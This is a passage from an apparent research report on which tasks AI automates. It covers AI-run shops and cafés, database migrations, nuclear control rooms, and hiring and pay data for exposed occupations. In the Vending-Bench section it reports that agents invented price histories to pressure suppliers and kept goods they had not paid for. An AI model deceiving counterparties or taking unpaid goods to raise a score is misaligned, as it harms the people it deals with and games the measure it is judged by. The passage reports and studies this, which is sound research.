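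Every gives figures for a much smaller support department. In one week in May 2026, Fin, an AI agent built into its customer-service software, took part in about 131 of 202 conversations (65%) and closed 81 of those (62%) without a person. People were involved in the other 50 or so. A closed conversation isn't always a solved problem, because some customers give up.

The company Every describes the work left to its customer service manager only as "complex cases that require high-touch interaction". That could cover at least three obstacles. Fin, its AI agent, may have had no rule for the case, which the company could fix by writing one. Fin may have lacked permission to make an exception, which depends on how much money the company will let an agent give away. Or the customer may have wanted to talk to a person, which could happen even if Fin never made a mistake. A firm that recorded the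 reason for every handover would know which of its remaining cases AI was likely to take next.

### Running a shop for profit

Running a shop involves few written rules, but success is easy to measure. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a messaging platform, while people filled the shelves.

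The agent lost money. A customer offered $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, and the agent replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. It also gave Anthropic's employees a 25% discount, although they were almost all of its customers. When one of them pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

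Profit was easy to measure, but nobody had trained the model on it. Anthropic had trained Claude to be a helpful assistant, and suspects that this made it too willing to agree to customers' requests. A low score during reinforcement learning would have changed the model's parameters, but the losses didn't. The agent could only make notes, and it didn't reliably learn from them. This is consistent with the verifiability view, which is about tasks that AI gets to practise, but it means forecasters can't assume AI will be good at a job just because performance is easy to measure.

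Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) reports that the shop did much better in the project's second phase, when weeks with a loss became rare. Anthropic had switched to newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and then 4.5, and added software for tracking customers and an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost. One of the most useful changes was requiring the agent to research prices and delivery dates before quoting them. The agent then quoted higher prices and longer waits, but both were more realistic.

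Some of this improvement came from giving a vague job more rules and a more clearly defined frame. Nobody can say how much, because the models and tools changed at the same time and the employees were getting tired of haggling.

A second AI agent, installed as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80%, but the agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and the shop gave three times as many refunds. Anthropic thinks the chief executive and the shopkeeper shared many weaknesses because they ran on the same model. This is a small example of the shared blind spots that Catalini and colleagues warn about when AI checks AI.

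Requests that nobody had planned for still caused trouble. One employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to agree until another employee told them about a 1958 American law that bans trading in onion futures. A check on the price and delivery date would not have caught this, because somebody had to notice that an odd request might raise a legal question.

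Training an agent on a real shop's profit would be difficult because the shop can't repeat a week with the same customers, whereas a model can attempt the same bank reconciliation 16 times. If the shop loses $200 in a week, the developer also can't tell from that figure which of the week's decisions caused the loss.

A simulation solves the first problem. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, models start with $500 and run a vending machine for a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra ends with $15,515 on average. But the agents can raise their profit in ways a real owner would regret. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5.5 invented price histories to use against suppliers, and that GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for. Training on profit alone would reward both behaviors, just as a check on the final balance rewards an invented adjustment.

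Real businesses run by AI agents have gone much worse than the simulated one. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a café in Stockholm, with an agent based on Google's Gemini in charge and people making the coffee. The agent arranged the electricity, the outdoor seating permits and the job advertisements. It also ordered 3,000 rubber gloves, and tinned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). An Andon Labs employee thought the agent lost track of earlier orders when they dropped out of the text it could process at once.

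In November, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reported that the café had fewer than ten purchases on most days. On many days, running the AI cost as much as the café took in. The company's shop in San Francisco had a similar problem with memory. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent there dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a lateness policy it had written.

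The newest models have had a very short trial. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five online businesses. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, reports that each business had $1,000 and no human help. All 15 lost money. Adding up the results for each model gives:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 |
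| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first because it spent the least. An agent that did nothing would have beaten all three. Most new businesses run by people would also lose money in their first 77 hours, so the trial is weak evidence about whether AI can run a company. It does show that profit can be a misleading score over a short period, since advertising spending counts at once and the customers may come later or not at all. Training a model on such results would teach it to avoid spending.

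### Changing a live database

Engineers who maintain computer systems write code, type commands and read error messages, much as programmers do. But Beckett (2026) argues in *The Verifiability Gap in Production Engineering* that this work lacks the quick, easily obtained feedback that allowed AI to learn programming. One of Beckett's examples is changing the structure of a database that is spread over many servers and in constant use.

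Suppose an online shop stores each customer's full name in one field and wants to split it into a first name and a surname. It has 40 million customers and can't close while engineers make the change. They would usually do it in stages:

1. Add the two new fields and leave them empty.
2. Change the shop's software so that it saves every new or edited name in both the old field and the new ones.
3. Copy the 40 million existing names into the new fields, in small batches.
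4. Switch the software to reading the new fields.
5. Delete the old field.

An AI can write the code for every stage, and tests can check that code on a copy of the database. At 2,000 names a second, the copying in the third stage takes about five and a half hours. Somebody has to watch the shop during that time and slow the copying if customers start waiting at the checkout. The right speed depends on how busy the shop is and what else is going wrong that day.

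Suppose the copying program reads a batch of old names and writes them to the new fields a second later. If a customer changes their name within that second, the program overwrites the change with the old name. This didn't show up in the tests because nobody was editing names in the copy. No alarm goes off, since every request appears to succeed. The shop may hear about it two weeks later, when a parcel goes out under the wrong name.

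By then, the engineers may have deleted the old field. Restoring the whole database from a backup would erase two weeks of orders, so they have to find and repair the damaged names one by one. When a model practices programming, a failed test costs a fraction of a cent and the model can try again immediately. Here, the first clear signal arrives after two weeks, and the shop can't return to its earlier state without losing those orders.

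A correct written procedure doesn't remove the risk. Beckett describes how an engineer at Amazon's cloud business followed one in 2017 to take a few servers offline, but mistyped an input. The command removed far more servers than intended, including some that other parts of Amazon's storage system relied on, and the restart took hours. Neither the procedure nor the command showed what else depended on those servers.

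Engineers can create a partial score by trying a change on a small share of customers first. If one request in 1,000 normally fails and the new software receives 10,000 requests, ten failures would be normal and 20 would be a good reason to stop. This method catches errors that make requests fail, but it would miss the overwritten names. Beckett expects AI to do best in the parts of the job that have such measurements, such as forecasting how many servers a company will need.

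Beckett considers the wider problem structural, partly because companies have good reasons to keep their records private. An account of a failure can expose weaknesses to attackers, and a good procedure is an advantage over competitors. AI therefore has few examples to imitate, as well as little to practise on. But developers can create some practice cases by breaking a test system on purpose. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) gives agents the logs, alerts and measurements from 59 failures of this general kind and has them identify the causes, which IBM already knows. An agent can attempt each case any number of times.

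In May 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored 47% at diagnosing failures from saved records, although the strict scoring gave no credit to answers that missed any of the causes. Models that investigated for longer didn't do better, and often blamed unrelated problems that had occurred at the same time. Newer models would probably score higher, since diagnosis can now be scored quickly and objectively. Diagnosis from saved records is still easier to practise than deciding whether to pause a change while customers are using the system. Large cloud companies have an advantage with these live decisions, because they can increasingly record their own engineers' calls, messages and decisions during real failures.

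### Control rooms

Control-room jobs show that what AI could learn to do differs from what a company may let it do. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index gives these jobs high scores for trainability. At a nuclear reactor, for example, instruments report temperatures and pressures continuously, the safe limits are explicit, and operators already train on simulators that reproduce their own control room. An AI could practise an emergency thousands of times on such a simulator.

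American rules nevertheless allow only people licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and trainees they supervise, to operate a reactor's controls, and require a minimum number of licensed operators on each shift. Even if AI improved, these requirements would remain unless the regulator changed them.

The regulator has good reason to be slow. Suppose replacing operators with AI saves a plant $1 million a year, and a serious accident costs $10 billion. The saving disappears if AI raises the yearly chance of an accident by one in 10,000:

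$10 billion × 0.0001 = $1 million

An increase this small would cause one extra accident in 10,000 years of running a reactor, so nobody could detect it from experience. Simulators can provide many more trials, but only of failures that somebody thought to include. At Three Mile Island in 1979, a light on the control panel led operators to believe that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and they cut back the emergency cooling water. An AI that had practised only with accurate instruments might make the same mistake.

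A plant can still use AI to watch the readings and suggest what to do, while a licensed operator decides. That would automate part of the monitoring without removing anyone from the shift, because the rules require enough operators for an emergency, when there is far more to do than on an ordinary night.

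## What data on use, hiring and pay show

The examples from accounting, law and operations were hand-picked, and others might have supported a different view. Records covering thousands of tasks or millions of workers should give a better test. Economists have mainly used logs of what people ask AI to do, along with payroll and survey data on who has a job.

### What people hand over to Claude

Much of the research on AI use relies on the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports in which Anthropic matches conversations with Claude to O\*NET tasks. The index separates conversations in which people delegate a task to Claude from those in which they work on it with Claude.

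Delegation doesn't seem to be rising steadily. Anthropic (2026) compared a week in February with a sample from the previous November and found slightly more collaboration, both in the Claude app and among customers who connect Claude to their own software. The ten most common tasks also made up a smaller share of the app's use.

When a user delegates a task to Claude, the conversation log doesn't prove that the task is automated, because it doesn't show what the user does afterward. For example, the user may send a letter Claude wrote as it is or rewrite half of it.

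In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded less often on tasks that would take a person longer. When tasks were weighted by success and importance, Claude covered large parts of the work of data entry keyers and database architects. Every view implies that data entry will be automated early. Designing a database, like programming, follows few explicit rules but is easy to test, so Claude's coverage of that job fits the verifiability view better than the rule-based view. However, this is only one occupation, and Anthropic measured success by asking Claude about each conversation, so plausible mistakes may have been counted as successes.

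According to Enterprise DNA (2026), Anthropic surveyed about 9,700 Claude users for the June 2026 edition, and roughly half said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks. The share among all office workers is probably lower, because people who find Claude useful are more likely to use it.

One company's logs also omit work people do with other companies' AI. Anthropic's measure shows any Claude use for only 7.6% of the O\*NET tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match.

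That measure, from *Labor market impacts of AI* (Massenkoff and McCrory, 2026), depends on both recorded use and GPT-4's 2023 ratings of which tasks were exposed to AI. A task scores zero if it appears fewer than 100 times in the sample or if GPT-4 rated it unexposed. Other tasks score between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores for those that people mostly delegate. A task that GPT-4 rated unexposed would score zero even if people started using Claude heavily for it, so the measure can't show whether the 2023 ratings were right.

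### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence on hiring comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), first released in 2025 and revised in August 2026. They used records from ADP, which handles payroll for firms with more than 26 million American workers. Their main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. They sorted occupations into five groups by the GPT-4 exposure ratings from Eloundou and colleagues.

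There was no mass displacement. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed group. But among workers aged 22 to 25, it fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the more exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (89/110 = 0.81). Older workers showed no comparable gap.

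Employers mostly hired fewer young people instead of dismissing more of them. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies that use Claude also described few layoffs but less hiring.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar result when they replaced the GPT-4 ratings with each of five other measures, including one based on conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. Employment of young workers in the most exposed group fell by 10% to 13%, depending on the measure.

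### Explanations other than AI

Exposed occupations differ from others in many ways, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked whether some of these differences could explain the gap. The table compares employment growth among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most and least exposed groups, using firms with records going back to 2018.

| Difference between occupations that the comparison accounts for | Shortfall in the most exposed group |
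|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9 points |
| All three | 8 points, not statistically significant |

Accounting for education changes the estimate most, but the change is hard to interpret. The pandemic may have left recent graduates less well prepared, in which case the smaller estimate, which accounts for education, is closer to the effect of AI. But AI may also be best at the kind of knowledge that universities teach. If so, accounting for education removes part of the effect the researchers are trying to measure.

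The pandemic also disrupted the earlier trend. By mid-2020, employment of young workers in the most exposed occupations had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed. It then fell by about 30 points, to about 17 points below its pre-pandemic level, and was still falling after interest rates had peaked.

A more serious problem is that the gap between 2022 and 2024 was 13.2 points in the ADP data but only 2.2 points in the national American Community Survey, where it could be zero. The two sources agree closely on professional, information and financial services, with gaps of 23 and 21 points, and disagree most about education, health and public administration. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights its survey may explain part of the difference. ADP's customers are also larger than the average firm, so some young people may have found similar jobs at small firms outside the sample.

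Other researchers have found little or no effect. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) describes a study by Lambert and Schindler in which the apparent effect of AI on junior hiring shrank sharply, often to nearly zero, once they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated the analysis as closely as they could with ADP data and still found an effect. The results may differ because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements instead.

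Gan also looked for an effect on young workers in the Current Population Survey and found none. That test could detect a change of about 0.8 percentage points in the share of people in work, but it couldn't detect changes in hiring, because a graduate who doesn't get a programming job and works in a café instead counts as an employed café worker.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026), which publishes updates of the ADP figures, cites two more studies with conflicting results. Johnston and Makridis found employment gains at the sector level. Tucker found that hiring of young workers fell immediately after ChatGPT appeared, although some of the decline may have started earlier.

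AI probably explains some of the fall in hiring of young professionals, because the payroll and survey data agree on those sectors and the gap kept widening after interest rates peaked. How much it explains is still unclear.

### Which occupations lost young workers

The declines were largest in occupations where people delegate work to Claude. Employment growth at ages 22 to 25 was about 10 points lower for each standard deviation increase in an occupation's delegation score, after accounting for collaborative and overall use. The difference was under 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and close to zero for workers over 40. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster in occupations with more collaborative use.

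This suggests that automation affects hiring differently than assistance does, but it doesn't explain why people delegate some tasks and not others. They might delegate a task because it has clear rules, a reliable check or a complete brief, or because mistakes would do little harm.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also compared codified knowledge, which people can learn from books and written procedures, with tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations that need more codified knowledge. Codified knowledge is broader than rule-based work, since their measure includes law and mathematics, where textbooks don't give rules for winning a case or finding a proof. The link between codified knowledge and slower growth was also no longer statistically significant once they accounted for college education. Experienced workers did better in occupations that need more tacit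 knowledge, and that result held after the same adjustment.

Gan used a more direct measure of routine work. White-collar occupations one standard deviation more routine than average had about 5% lower employment growth between 2019 and 2025, after accounting for AI capability and other factors. But there was almost no correlation (−0.07) between how routine an occupation was and how much of its work a language model judged AI able to do, which counts against the rule-based view as an account of what AI can do. Ordinary software could have caused the slower growth, as it did in earlier decades.

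### Doing work and judging it

Gan mainly asked whether AI reduces the need for people who produce work more than for those who judge it. A language model scored 19,265 O\*NET tasks by how much they involve execution, such as drafting or calculating, rather than evaluation, such as auditing or approving. Programmers do a lot of execution, while underwriters do more evaluation. This distinction resembles Shipper's picture of an agent doing the work and a person judging it, although the score doesn't measure whether anyone has framed the task.

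Between 2019 and 2025, employment growth was about 7% lower for every extra ten percentage points of an occupation's work that was execution, after accounting for AI capability, routine work and interest rates. Most of this difference was between broad families of occupations, such as office support and health care. Within families, the difference was only about 1.4% and wasn't statistically significant.

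O\*NET already has ratings of how much an occupation involves activities such as inspecting, monitoring and coaching. When Gan included these ratings along with AI capability and the other factors, the execution score explained only another 1.1 percentage points of the variation in employment growth, while the O\*NET ratings added 5.8.

If AI had caused the pattern, the pattern should have become stronger after ChatGPT appeared. The table shows how much more slowly employment grew each year for every ten extra points on each score. The exposure figures also control for execution and routine work.

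| Period | Execution score | GPT-4 exposure rating |
|---|---|---|
| 2016–2019 | 1.39% | 0.56% |
| 2019–2022 | 0.95% | 0.35% |
| 2022–2025 | 1.36% | 0.89% |

Execution-heavy occupations were already growing more slowly before 2022, and Gan found the same pattern as far back as 2012. The test could miss a moderate change because it can reliably detect only shifts of at least about 0.9 points a year. The link with exposure was stronger after 2022 than in the pandemic years, but the difference from 2016–2019 wasn't statistically significant.

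One result looks more like an effect of AI. Between 2022 and 2025, employment fell by an average of 4.6% in white-collar occupations that were above the median for both execution and Claude use. It grew by 6.9% where both were low and by about 3.5% where only one was high. Adding the separate effects of execution and Claude use would predict almost no change where both were high, so the decline was larger than expected. But the extra decline could be due to chance (p = 0.14).

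Gan also compared the same occupations across sectors. After 2022, execution-heavy occupations grew more slowly in sectors where more firms had used AI in 2017. The estimate for 2016–2019 was about the same size, though less certain, and the post-2022 result reversed once Gan accounted for firms' use of cloud services and specialised software. The evidence that AI caused a change after 2022 is therefore weak.

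Producing more work with AI can still put pressure on the people who check it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) report in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents at the company were working six hours for every hour employees worked. Even non-technical staff would have needed half the working week to read everything their agents produced. Junior technical staff made up a smaller share of hires, and managers increasingly looked for judgement and autonomy. These findings fit the views that emphasise the work of framing tasks and checking results, but an AI developer is an unusual employer.

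Gan's example of the International Conference on Learning Representations, a machine-learning conference, suggests that organisations can also expand their capacity to check work. The conference reviewed 1,565 papers in 2019 and 19,474 in 2026, yet each paper still received about four reviews. The organisers managed this partly by requiring an author of every paper to register as a reviewer. But the average review shrank from 507 words in 2022 to 439 in 2026.

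### Pay

Pay has changed much less than employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between more and less exposed occupations. Young people who did get jobs in exposed occupations didn't start on noticeably lower pay. The data exclude bonuses and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs.

Gan found that average wages rose faster in execution-heavy occupations, by about 1% over six years for every ten extra points on the execution score. The average could have risen because lower-paid workers left, even if nobody got a pay rise. Suppose an occupation has five workers on $40,000 and five on $80,000. If three of the lower-paid workers leave and everyone else's salary stays the same, the average rises from $60,000 to about $68,600.

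Automation can also raise pay by making a worker more productive. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, explains a model by Gans and Goldfarb in which a job's output is the quality of each of its tasks multiplied together. Suppose a job has four tasks and the worker does each at a quality of 1, so output is 1. If a machine takes over one task at quality θ, the worker has a third more time for each of the others, and output becomes

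θ × (4/3)³ ≈ 2.37θ

Output rises if θ is above 0.42, so even a machine much worse than the worker can be useful. The firm may then pay the worker more, but whether it hires more people depends on how much its customers buy. In Imas's example, ten workers each go from making one calculator a day to ten. The firm then needs only one worker if it can still sell only ten calculators a day, but 15 if lower prices let it sell 150.

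Hiring and pay are therefore weak evidence about the order in which AI automates tasks, though useful evidence about what happens to workers.

### How far to trust the scores

The choice of exposure measure can change the conclusion. In Gan's data for 2022–2025, heavier Claude use predicted a fall in employment, and a new score for AI capability added nothing to the prediction. When Gan replaced that score with the 2023 GPT-4 ratings, which are also meant to measure what AI can do, the ratings predicted the fall and Claude use no longer clearly did.

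People also disagree about how to score tasks. Gan had four people rate 200 tasks from 0 to 100 for execution, and two raters differed by an average of 24 points on the same task. The language model predicted the average of any three raters better than the fourth rater did, so the execution score is a reasonable summary of human opinion. Raters might disagree even more about whether a task has a settled frame, since that depends on the firm and on who is asking.

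The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Predicting AI job exposure*, thinks predicting which jobs are exposed to AI is mostly impossible, and proposes checking any method against the past. Accountants should have been among the most exposed to a century of calculating machines and software, yet their numbers kept growing. The internet barely changed what it took to be a good journalist, but it destroyed the local advertising monopolies that paid journalists' salaries. A list of a taxi driver's tasks in 2005 would not have suggested that smartphones were a threat.

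Evans also argues that even today, a list of tasks can't describe a job. A consulting firm's client receives slides but isn't mainly paying for them. Evans compares the O\*NET lists to early attempts to program a computer to recognise a cat by writing down every step.

This is a strong objection to forecasts of how many accountants or lawyers there will be, but a weaker one to forecasts about tasks. Software took over much of the accountants' arithmetic, as the rule-based view predicted, even though the profession grew. But Evans's second argument does matter for testing the rival views, because a short O\*NET description leaves out most of what determines whether a task has a frame. "Prepare reports" could mean filling in a template or working out why a company is losing money.

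### Comparing the properties directly

None of these studies compares rules, verifiability and frame against the same outcome. Gan comes closest, scoring routine work, execution and AI capability in one analysis of employment, but does not score verifiability or frame. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink's index measures how feasible it is to train AI on a task, not whether firms later automated it.

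A direct comparison could follow 2,000 tasks at 50 firms for three years. The researchers would describe each task from the firm's own records and measure its properties at the start, before they knew which tasks AI would take over:

- **Rules:** the share of past cases that the firm's written procedure settles without anyone using judgement.
- **Verifiability:** how often experts agree on whether a result is right, how quickly someone can score an attempt, and how many past cases have known answers.
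- **Frame:** how many questions a competent newcomer has to ask before starting.
- **Costs:** how long it takes to check one new result, and what a mistake would cost the firm.

This way of measuring what people do would avoid relying on a language model's opinion of a one-line description. The researchers would also record how often the task comes up, how long it takes and how many examples of it are public, because any of these could explain why AI automates it early.

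They would need to record two dates for each task. The first is when AI can produce work that is usable without edits. To find it, they would test the latest models every three months and have experts judge the work without knowing its source. The second is when the firm starts using AI for at least 90% of cases without anyone redoing the work. Verifiability might predict the first date, and how serious mistakes are might predict the second.

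For each outcome, the analysis could estimate

log-odds that the task crosses the threshold this quarter = a + r × rules + v × verifiability + f × frame + c × costs + other factors

with every property measured in standard deviations. If v were 0.5 and r were 0.1, a task one standard deviation more verifiable would have about 65% higher odds of crossing the threshold each quarter, while one equally far above average on rules would have only about 11% higher odds.

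The main difficulty is that the properties tend to occur together. If rules and frame had a correlation of 0.8, the researchers would need about 2.8 times as many tasks to separate their effects as they would if the two were uncorrelated (1 / (1 − 0.8²)). They should therefore include many tasks like the playbook review, which has a clear frame but no agreed score, and fewer like the bank reconciliation.

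Even then, some hidden feature of the tasks could explain the results. Firms could reduce this risk by randomly choosing which tasks get a detailed procedure, which get a complete brief, and which get a tool that makes results quicker to check. If the tasks with complete briefs were automated sooner and those with procedures weren't, that would be good evidence for the frame view over the rule-based one. Firms could use the checking tool to test the cost view, but only a developer could test verifiability, by training copies of the same model with and without a reliable score.
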